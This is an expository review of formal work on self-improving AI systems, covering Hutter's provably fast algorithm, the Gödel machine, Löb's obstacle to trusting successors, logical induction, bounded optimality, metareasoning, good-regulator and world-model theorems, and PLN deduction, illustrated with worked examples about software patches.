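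In his 2007 colloquium talk, Omohundro said that a system that writes its own software should start from an exact specification of the problem, a description of the hardware and a probability distribution over the cases it will face, and should produce provably correct code with the shortest expected running time. Usually nobody supplies the distribution, so the system has to estimate it from the cases it meets. The system then uses logic to determine which programs are correct and probability to choose among them. This is a good reason to take frequencies into account, but it has nothing to do with undecidability. The frequencies can also remain implicit, since the same program would do best on a benchmark of recorded lookups without anyone calculating q.

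### Improving programs by proof alone

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that looks for better programs by proof and has no utility function. It starts with a program p*, or a formal specification of what to compute, and an input x. Three processes then run in parallel:

- *Process A* gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system and looks for those which establish that some program p always gives the same result as p* and that its running time on x is at most t(x). It adds each such pair of a program and a time bound to a list.
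- *Process B* gets another 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the input x and records the program with the lowest one.
- *Process C* gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program that B currently has on record for 1 step, then starts again and allows 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program whenever B has found one. When a run finishes, C prints the result and everything stops.

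Hutter proves that for every program p with such a proof, the whole algorithm finishes within

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its unsuccessful runs together take fewer steps than the next run allows, and the limit that finally suffices is at most twice what is necessary, which makes at most 4 × t(x) steps. Since C has only 80% of the time, this becomes 5 × t(x).

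For example, the standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and a method by Volker Strassen takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes a constant times n² log n. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of about 5 of it on large enough matrices, even though the algorithm's builder didn't know the method.

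The difficulty is that "large enough" may mean extremely large. The constant c is the time process A needs to reach the right proof. Hutter estimates it as 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, the factor 40 × 2^(L+1) alone is more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous", though he hopes that better theorem provers could reduce them.

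As a design, however, the algorithm shows that improving code under undecidability does not require probabilities. It ignores programs that have no proof. The form of the theorem that A looks for and B's comparison of two time bounds determine what counts as an improvement. Process B does divide its time among the pairs on the list in a way that resembles a probability distribution. Each pair gets a share of 2^−(l+m), where l and m are the lengths of the program and the bound, and these shares add up to at most 1. But the shares are only a schedule that favours short programs, and the algorithm never revises them in the light of evidence or combines them with values.

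The algorithm replaces the program it runs, but it cannot change its own proof search or its division of time. It could not accept itself as a candidate either, because the formal system cannot prove that the algorithm gives the same results as p*, a point Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, since the algorithm's correctness depends on the system's proofs being reliable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

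### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine removes the restriction to a fixed proof search. Its initial software consists of a program for dealing with its environment and a proof searcher, and a rewrite may replace any part of either. The searcher works with axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs of actions, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the rules of probability. One further axiom states the machine's goal as a utility function, typically

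u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ].

In this formula, s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, and r(τ) is the reward at time τ. The sum runs from the present to the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ. This distribution may be unknown, as long as the axioms describe a set of distributions that contains it.

The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

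u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine switches to the new program, and if it is 0, the machine keeps running its present program, including the search for other rewrites. The symbol ⊕ means that the rest of the state s is unchanged.

In the patch example, a tested patch worth about +1.6 only had to beat leaving the code alone. A Gödel machine would also have to prove that installing the patch was better than searching further. Suppose its axioms implied that ten more minutes of search would on average find an alternative worth 2, after subtracting the utility lost by searching, and that the machine could install only one of the two. The target theorem would then be false, and the machine would have to keep searching.

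Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out after proving a target theorem has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This follows almost immediately, because the target theorem asserts the same thing. But the optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find such a proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that none exists for some environments and utility functions, and that a machine with limited resources must do without improvements whose proofs are too long for it.

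This design satisfies the architecture claim from the start, since the utility function and the probability axioms are in memory, where the searcher can read them and a rewrite can change them. The searcher also has a probability distribution over the proof-generating programs it might try, and gives each one time in proportion to its probability. Hutter's algorithm has a similar schedule, but in the Gödel machine a rewrite may improve the schedule too.

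Even so, the machine may never calculate an expected utility, because, as Schmidhuber points out, it has to prove only which of two utilities is higher. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible time to install, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is better without calculating either utility. The design doesn't depend on probabilities either. Schmidhuber allows any utility function that can be formalised, including one that measures worst-case performance, and a proof about the worst case needs no probabilities.

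The explicit goal may also disappear later. The machine may replace its utility function if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. In an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, it may delete the proof searcher to save time. Improvement by proof does require a formal statement of what counts as better, because otherwise the machine would have nothing to prove. In Hutter's algorithm, that statement is "the same results within a lower time bound", which specifies much less than a utility function does.

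### Successors that use the same proofs

A proof that a rewrite is good has to cover what the rewritten system will do, and that may include further rewrites on the strength of further proofs. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

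The proof uses a self-referential sentence C. Gödel's methods let us construct C so that T proves C is equivalent to □C → P.

1. If T proves C, then T proves □C → P. T also proves □C, because it can verify that a given proof of C is correct. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □C → □P.
2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. It therefore proves □C → P.
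3. But this is equivalent to C, so T has proved C. It can verify that too, which gives □C, and P follows by step 2.

T can therefore prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway. (If P is the sentence 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.)

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences for systems that design their successors. Suppose a system takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a faster successor with the same rule. From that rule, the system can infer that T will have proved safe any action the successor takes. To conclude that those actions *will* be safe, it must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that T already proves safe. It would therefore have to check each of the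 successor's possible actions in advance, although the point of building a faster successor is to find actions its designer has not thought of.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes the "Vingean principle" to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. This principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, says that a theory of trust must allow for a system that cannot predict what its successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later used the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about such a successor in general terms.

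The system can prove that a successor is trustworthy if the successor uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way.

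This doesn't affect the proof about binary search, which assumes nothing about what T proves. The obstacle arises when a rewrite affects the part of the system that acts on proofs. Designers can avoid it by making that part permanent, as in Hutter's algorithm, but the system then relies on their confidence in T and can never improve its own standards of proof.

Schmidhuber argues that when a Gödel machine proves the target theorem, the proof automatically covers all later changes that result from the present one. This is true of any such proof, but these proofs may be rarer than his examples suggest, because Löb's theorem limits what the machine can prove about a new program that also contains a searcher acting on proofs from the same axioms.

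Yampolskiy lists a related problem, the procrastination paradox. If a change is just as good and just as likely to happen later as now, a system may postpone it forever. A Gödel machine could get stuck this way because its target theorem requires switching to be strictly better than continuing. Schmidhuber also considers a version with ≥ instead of >, which would let the machine switch when the two are equal. A utility function that penalized delay would remove the tie.

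### Trust through expected utility

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents can trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of this kind. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them.

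The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, that is, an action for every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility. For any policy that includes self-modifications, we can construct another that produces the same outward behaviour without them. The theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's utility depends only on this behaviour. The two policies then have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

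Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They also consider an agent that makes one choice at a time, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too and may end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. To exclude these cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. They admit that the agent's trust in itself then comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about its decisions.

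These theorems show that expected-utility maximisation can be stable under certain conditions, but not that a stable system must maximise expected utility. The fairness assumption also leaves out an important reason for self-improvement. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a rewrite that produces the same behaviour with less computation has no value.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

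Another problem with the critic's argument concerns probability itself. Suppose a prover runs out of time before it can show that a new routine always returns the same result as the old one, and suppose that the claim is true. Standard probability theory gives this mathematical truth a probability of 1, as it does every logical consequence of what a reasoner knows. The theory therefore doesn't allow for logical uncertainty, the term researchers use for a reasoner's doubt about something it hasn't finished working out.

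The 10% chance of breakage in the patch example could be a frequency among similar patches. This substitute is workable, but it does not specify which patches count as similar or how further analysis of the code should change the figure. Standard probability theory cannot settle these questions without an extension, because undecidability leaves a system unsure about facts such as whether a patch will break the code.

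Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, propose one such extension, called logical induction. They imagine a market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, and that risks only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits from these prices. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.)

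Suppose the market has a share in the correctness of each rewrite in an endless series, and proofs eventually show that 90% of the rewrites are correct. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader who bought one share of each would gain 40 cents per share on average, and the profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot stay at 50 cents.

Prices can also rise before proofs are found. Suppose a quick program generates a series of rewrites that are all provably correct, but each proof takes a very long time to find. A trader who bought every share would profit as long as prices remained well below $1, so the prices must approach $1 along the series, even for rewrites that still lack a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor assigns high probabilities to its future beliefs being accurate. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this self-trust,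 because the inductor does not have to prove that those beliefs are accurate.

All of these guarantees concern the long run. The definition rules out only unlimited profits, so the prices may be badly wrong on any finite number of days. A system that has to decide today about one particular rewrite has no guarantee about that rewrite.

The method is also far too slow for practical use. Each day, the known algorithm has to consider more of the infinitely many polynomial-time strategies and search for prices that none of those considered can exploit by much. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the same work, compares the method with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out, rather than with efficient methods of approximate inference. The aim was to describe good reasoning under logical uncertainty, as a first step towards models of agents that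 reason about themselves. A logical inductor has explicit probabilities but no utility function, so a system that used a logical inductor would still need a way to choose what to do.

### Betting on changes without proofs

Suppose a self-improving system has 100 candidate patches with the same utilities as before, 5 for a sound patch and −60 for a broken one. The prover shows that 30 of them are sound and runs out of time on the other 70. The system gains 150 by installing only the proved patches. If 4 of the other 70 are broken, installing all 70 as well would add 66 × 5 − 4 × 60, which is 90. If 6 are broken, it would add 64 × 5 − 6 × 60, which is −40.

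If the system installs only the proved patches, it misses a gain of 90 in the first case. To do better, it needs a way to tell the two cases apart, at least roughly. It might estimate the rate of breakage and compare it with the break-even rate of 7.7%. Or it might use tests instead of proofs, as several self-improving systems have done in practice. Its probabilities and utilities would then be implicit in the choice of tests and pass mark.

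Explicit probabilities can improve such bets, but they cannot overcome undecidability. Suppose a procedure could assign every program a probability of stopping that was above one half if the program stops and below one half if it doesn't. Checking which side of one half the number was on would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Every computable way of assigning these probabilities must therefore fail to put some programs on the right side. The same is true of the probability that a rewrite is an improvement. A system that considers arbitrary programs and always reaches a decision will reject some sound changes or accept some broken ones, whether or not it uses probabilities.

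## Theorems about what a competent agent must contain

The axioms of rational choice and the limits of proof don't settle what a self-improving system must contain, since a proof searcher and a table with two rows can both guide changes to a program. To answer that question, some researchers have studied which program is best for a given machine, taking into account the resources that computation uses. Others have started from an agent that succeeds at many tasks and worked out what can be learned about the world from its choices.

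### The best program for a limited machine

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, objected that economists judged people's choices without considering how people could arrive at them. People and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. Simon proposed judging the procedure that leads to a choice, a standard he called procedural rationality. The procedure he studied most was "satisficing", in which an agent deliberates until it finds an option that reaches a preset "aspiration level". For example, a system might install the first patch it finds with an expected utility above 1, without comparing it with the others.

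Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, grant that Simon's work describes real decision-makers well but find no general method of design in it. They distinguish four standards that a designer might aim for:

- *Perfect rationality.* The agent maximises expected utility at every instant. Choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
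- *Calculative rationality.* The agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality.* For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action. But finding it also takes time, and this problem is often harder than the original one.
- *Bounded optimality.* The agent runs whichever program does best on its machine in its environment.

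Let L_M be the set of programs that machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the value of running program l on M in environment E. A bounded-optimal program is then

l* = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E).

The time a program spends thinking counts against it, because the environment keeps changing while it thinks. As in Omohundro's 2012 model, the maximisation is part of the definition, and the program need not do any maximising itself. Russell and Subramanian deliberately leave room for systems that do the right thing without planning or reasoning. They agree with Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett's example was a philosophy department's procedure for admitting doctoral students.

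Limits on computation can also change which strategy is best, so a limited program isn't always a poor copy of an unlimited maximiser. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to betray each other in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

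Defining the best program, l*, is easier than finding it. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for one simple class of machines and illustrate the construction with an automated mail-sorting facility. A self-improving system would have to search for l* using the same limited machine that l* would run on, and the definition does not specify a search method.

### Compiling the decision about a patch

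Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, sorts the possible forms of knowledge by how they relate to an agent's basic objective of acting successfully, and treats some as compiled versions of others. A designer could compile the patch decision by working out the break-even point once and installing only the rule "accept if estimated breakage is under 7.7%". This rule still uses an explicit probability, but the gain of 5 and the loss of 60 are now only implicit in the threshold. Compiling further produces the two-row table, which has no explicit probability either.

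Suppose the company that owns the system connects it to something important, and the loss from a breakage rises from 60 to 600. The break-even probability of breakage falls to 5/605, or about 0.8%. The expected utility of a patch with an estimated 5% chance of breakage falls from +1.75 to −25.25, but the rule still accepts the patch, even though the probability estimate is as good as before. A system that calculates expected utility needs only the new loss figure to get this decision right, along with every other decision that depends on that loss.

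The main drawback of this ability to adapt is the effort of finding out the numbers. Suppose that assessing how much damage a patch could do uses up 0.5 units of utility, and that every patch has an estimated 5% chance of breaking something. If the loss is always 60, the assessment never changes a decision, and the system wastes 500 units on every thousand patches. If a share f of patches could cause a loss of 600, the assessment saves 25.25 units on each of those. It is worth doing when 25.25f > 0.5, or when f is above about 2%. Below that, the fixed rule is the better program, even though it sometimes leads to very bad decisions.

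A designer who expects a few dangerous patches could compile a longer rule that sets a threshold of 0.8% for patches to critical components. But a compiled rule covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. This is a particular problem for self-improving systems, because people are likely to give a system more important work as it becomes more capable, and a bad patch could then do more harm than when the designer set the threshold.

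Russell suggests that systems able to learn, use and convert between all the types of knowledge might be more competent, efficient and flexible at once. Such a system could store the 5 and the 60, use the 7.7% rule for routine decisions, and recompute the threshold whenever either number changed. This would satisfy the architecture claim, although most of the system's decisions would not use the utilities directly. But it would do no better than the rule alone if nobody noticed that the 60 was out of date.

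### Deciding how long to think

Choosing between a quick rule and a slow calculation is itself a decision, and reasoning about such decisions is known as metareasoning. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1971 of "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. On this approach, the value of a computation is

(expected utility of the action chosen after it) − (expected utility of the action chosen without it) − (cost of the time it takes).

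In the original patch example, all sound patches and half of broken ones pass the test. Without the test, the system refuses a patch that has a 10% chance of being broken, and gets 0. With it, the system installs the patch if it passes, for an expected value of 0.90 × 5 − 0.05 × 60, or 1.5. The test is therefore worth running if doing so reduces that value by less than 1.5.

Working this out also takes time. The system could first calculate whether the calculation was worthwhile, but that would take time too, and so on. Builders stop the regress by making one level a fixed procedure. Many chess programs have a simple policy for how far to look ahead. Others look one move ahead, then two, then three, so they have a move ready whenever time runs out. In 1989 Russell and Eric Wefald worked out parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a system could quickly estimate how a single computation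 would affect what it intended to do.

Russell and Subramanian consider these techniques useful but see no reason to think they are optimal. They instead judge the program as a whole. If it has a rule for when to stop thinking, V already includes the time spent applying the rule, and the program does not have to justify the rule while running.

So any system that reaches a decision uses at least one rule about how to think without first calculating that rule's expected utility. A self-improving system can revise the rule later, but only by using another procedure that it has not evaluated first. This rules out a system that derives every choice from explicit probabilities and utilities, but it does not refute the architecture claim.

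### Good regulators

Bounded optimality allows the best program to be a bare list of reactions, at least in some environments. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider a regulator that responds to each state s of a system with an action r, where s and r together determine an outcome z. Regulation is successful, by their definition, when the entropy of the outcomes,

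H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

To prove it, suppose one of the best regulators sometimes responded to a state with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these led to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would reduce the entropy, so the regulator wouldn't have been one of the best. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses just one of them. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, and in this sense Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system. They concluded that anyone who had built a successful regulator had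 also built a model, "whether it was done explicitly, or simply developed as the regulator was improved".

This is a very weak sense of "model". A system that discards every patch always ends up unchanged, so its outcomes have zero entropy and it counts as both a best regulator and a model of the patches, even though it ignores them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the function may be constant in this way. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a system that broke itself with every patch would be equally predictable.

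Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator could work equally well without being a model, though they thought such regulators needlessly complex. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post, cites doubts by the mathematical physicist John Baez about whether Conant and Ashby's paper proves what it sets out to prove, and suggests that people may have relied on its confident title. In *A “good regulator theorem” for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They infer that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its original setting, and develop a similar idea in a different way.

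### Competence when circumstances change

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt reached a stronger conclusion by requiring an agent to cope with changes in its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they show that such an agent must have learned a causal model of how its data arise. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises their requirement as low regret across a family of interventions, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible performance.

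Suppose small patches break the system less often than large ones. This might be because small patches are safer in themselves, or because experienced engineers tend to write them. As long as nothing changes, a system can favour small patches without knowing which explanation is right. Then a new tool starts cutting every patch into small pieces. The pieces are safer than the original patches only if size was the cause. To decide well after any such change, whichever explanation is right, a system must be able to tell the two apart.

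Richens and Everitt's result applies regardless of the agent's training or architecture. This makes it useful as a theorem about information, but it also means the theorem gives no reason to prefer one architecture over another.

### Recovering probabilities from goals

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. They make three sets of assumptions:

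- *The environment* has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always observes the current state.
- *The goals* are sequences of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach s and do a, then arrive in s′", or a choice among several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.
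- *The agent* takes a goal and a history and returns one action, without randomising. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

They do not assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of rational choice. From its actions alone, an observer can estimate every transition probability.

Suppose the observer wants to know the chance p that an untested patch breaks a system, and the true value is 10%. Engineers repair the system after each breakage. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press button A and then install 50 patches, at most k of which break the system, or press button B and then install 50 patches, more than k of which break it. The agent can't affect how many patches break the system, so it does best to press the button for the more likely result.

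The observer repeats the question with increasing values of k. The chance that at most 4 of the 50 patches break the system is 43%, so a perfect agent presses B at k = 4. The chance that at most 5 do is 62%, so it presses A at k = 5. Dividing the value at which it switches by the number of patches gives 5/50, or 10%.

An agent with a failure rate of 30% may press the wrong button when the two chances are close. At k = 4, the worse option has about 76% of the better option's chance, which is above the required 70%, so the agent may switch to A. The observer would then estimate 4/50, or 8%. At k = 3 and k = 5, the chances are too far apart for such a mistake, so the only possible estimates are 8% and 10%.

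Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with fifty installations has depth 101. At that depth, with P at 10%, the error bound is about 4.2 percentage points for the perfect agent and 5.1 for the agent with the 30% failure rate. Halving the bound takes about four times the depth. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have accurate information about the probabilities if that rate doesn't rise on deep enough goals.

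The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true chance of breakage is 0.8% and the goal has the same depth, the error bound for a perfect agent is about 1.3 percentage points, more than the chance itself. When a breakage costs 600, the right decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 0.8%, and competence at this depth does not ensure that the agent's behaviour reveals which. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 percentage points would require competence at goals with a depth of about 16,000.

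The procedure resembles Savage's way of finding an agent's probabilities by comparing its bets with bets on coins, but it uses repeated installations instead of coins. Savage's method finds the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent actually succeeds, so their procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But each agent had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment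 is therefore good evidence that the procedure can find a model, but not that agents built without a model develop one.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

The bound does not constrain the transition probabilities when an agent is competent only at goals achieved in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure could give a tighter bound, because even a perfect agent of this kind could make the same choices whatever the value of a given transition probability.

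Suppose a system chooses whichever of two patches is more likely to leave it working immediately afterwards. It has to identify the safer patch, but it makes the same choice whether the chances of breakage are 5% and 10% or 1% and 40%. If the chances are equal, either patch is optimal, and nothing about those chances can be inferred from its choice.

For this reason, the theorem does not apply to the random-search design from the LessWrong thread, which tries a change and keeps it if a benchmark score improves. The design also pursues only one goal, whereas the theorem requires competence at many. It could make steady progress without containing a recoverable model of what its changes do. A system would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions if it had to accept a slower version now to reach a better one several changes later, and do this for many different goals.

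### Extensions and objections in 2026

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions if the failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could choose between A and B by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough.

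Cifuentes notes that the extension applies even to an agent that can't observe anything, including whether a patch has broken the system. To do well on the 50-patch goals, the agent must still press the right button, so its choices reveal the 10%. After that it can act at random, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. Its policy contains the information about the 10% only because the goal is about states it can't see. If its goals were only about its own observations, it could be optimal without any information about the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

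*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent performs well on average, rather than that it is competent at every goal. Suppose an agent faces bets in which one side wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. If its chance of winning is on average 5% below the best possible, it can be on the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time. Its choices must therefore carry most of the information about which side is better. Nayebi also proves that if two histories look the same at present but lead to very different chances of winning some bet, an agent that bets well must remember something that distinguishes them.

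However, Nayebi emphasises that a theorem of this kind can't show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. Even perfect performance on the test goals does not generally determine counterfactuals, such as whether a patch that broke the system would still have broken it if installed a day later. Under further assumptions, Nayebi shows that any two nearly perfect agents must make the same distinctions, but only up to a reversible recoding. For example, one agent might store 0.10 as a number while another spreads equivalent information over a million connection weights.

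*World Models in Pieces* (2026) disputes the assumption that an agent is competent at all goals, arguing that such agents are generally impossible in a world much larger than the agent. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so their behaviour may reveal less about the world, and the model that an observer recovers from it may be inaccurate. An agent that repairs databases well might contain accurate information about database patches but almost none about changes to its own learning algorithm, which matter most for self-improvement.

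### Information without a place of its own

These theorems establish half of the information claim for agents that meet their conditions. They show that an observer could recover probabilities, but they don't show the same for values, because the observer supplies the goal each time. Recovering an agent's own goals from its behaviour is a separate problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues note that even an observer who knows the environment's probabilities can solve it fully only by seeing the best policy in several environments.

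They also say that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A large enough table of goals and first moves would pass the 50-patch test without calculating anything. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues similarly that world models should not be part of the definition of reasoning, because including them confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. The mechanism claim is about computation, so it needs separate evidence.

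The recovered probabilities would not be explicit by Kirsh's criterion of quick access. The test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 possible transitions. Finding the switching point among 50 values of k takes about six questions if each one halves the range, so recovering the whole model would take about 12,000 questions. A system could question itself and write down the answers, but until it did, the model would not be in a form that its other components could use.

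Richens and colleagues still see their theorem as a reason to build agents with explicit models. If a general agent must learn a model anyway, avoiding an explicit one saves no effort, and having one makes planning and inspection easier. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it depends on those benefits rather than on the theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, and explores both keeping the model separate from the agent and combining the two. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise classifies some systems that predict observations and actions jointly as world models.

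*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes what happens in agents built on language models when such information is not stored in a dedicated place. Parts of a world model are spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. If the loss from a breakage rose from 60 to 600, an engineer might have to change the instructions, a threshold and the network's training, and could easily miss one.

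## OpenCog and NARS: logics with degrees of truth

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a single store that all of the system's components can read and change. The Atomspace is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. Its nodes stand for concepts, such as "patch", and its links for relations between them, such as one concept being a kind of another. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) explains that nodes and links can carry a truth value made up of two numbers, the item's probability and the confidence in that probability. Each rule of inference comes with a formula that calculates the conclusion's truth value from those of the premises.

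Many of these formulas come from Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a framework for uncertain reasoning. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) bases the framework on probability theory, partly because of a theorem by Richard Cox. Cox assumed that plausibility is a real number and that a statement's plausibility fixes that of its negation. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and of A given B, and that equivalent evidence leads to the same result however it is divided up. He showed that any measure with these properties is ordinary probability, perhaps on a different scale. The mathematician Michael Hardy later reached the same result from weaker assumptions, but he regretted having to assume that any two statements are comparable in plausibility. That assumption resembles completeness, the axiom of rational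 choice theory that Thornley disputed.

Goertzel and colleagues supplement probability theory with rules of thumb where it can't give an answer with reasonable resources. They also distance themselves from the most ardent Bayesians, who in their view often replace one set of unmotivated assumptions with equally unmotivated ones about prior probabilities.

### A deduction in PLN

Suppose a self-improving system has a tool that writes patches. Let A be the patches from this tool, B the patches to the system's cache, and C the patches that make the system faster. Of the tool's patches, 80% are to the cache, and 90% of all cache patches make the system faster. Of all patches, 20% are to the cache and 30% make the system faster. The system has to estimate what share of the tool's patches make it faster.

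PLN calls each of these shares a strength. Its standard deduction formula, which appears in Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, is

s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) / (1 − s_B).

The first term covers the tool's patches to the cache and is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The second covers the 20% of its patches that go elsewhere. Among all patches, 20% are to the cache and 90% of those make the system faster, which is 18% of the total. The other 12% that make it faster must be among the 80% that are not to the cache, so 15% of non-cache patches make the system faster. The second term is therefore 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03, and s_AC is 0.72 + 0.03, or 0.75.

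The formula assumes that A and C are independent both within B and outside it. Here, that means the tool's patches are as likely to make the system faster as anyone else's, both among patches to the cache and among other patches. The premises don't guarantee this. Suppose there are 1,000 patches, of which the tool wrote 25, including 20 to the cache. Exactly 20 patches to the cache fail to make the system faster, and they could be the tool's 20. Its other 5 could fail too, so the true share of the tool's patches that make the system faster could be 0%. It could also be 100% under the same premises.

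Goertzel concedes that the assumption is crude. He also gives a formula that treats concepts as spheres in a space of features, which he considers slightly less crude:

s_AC = s_AB × s_BC / min(1, s_AB + s_BC).

With the same numbers, this gives 0.72. The system cannot determine from either formula whether its tool is typical. If the tool specialised in difficult parts of the cache, the standard formula's estimate would be too optimistic, and the system could discover this only from the results of the tool's own patches.

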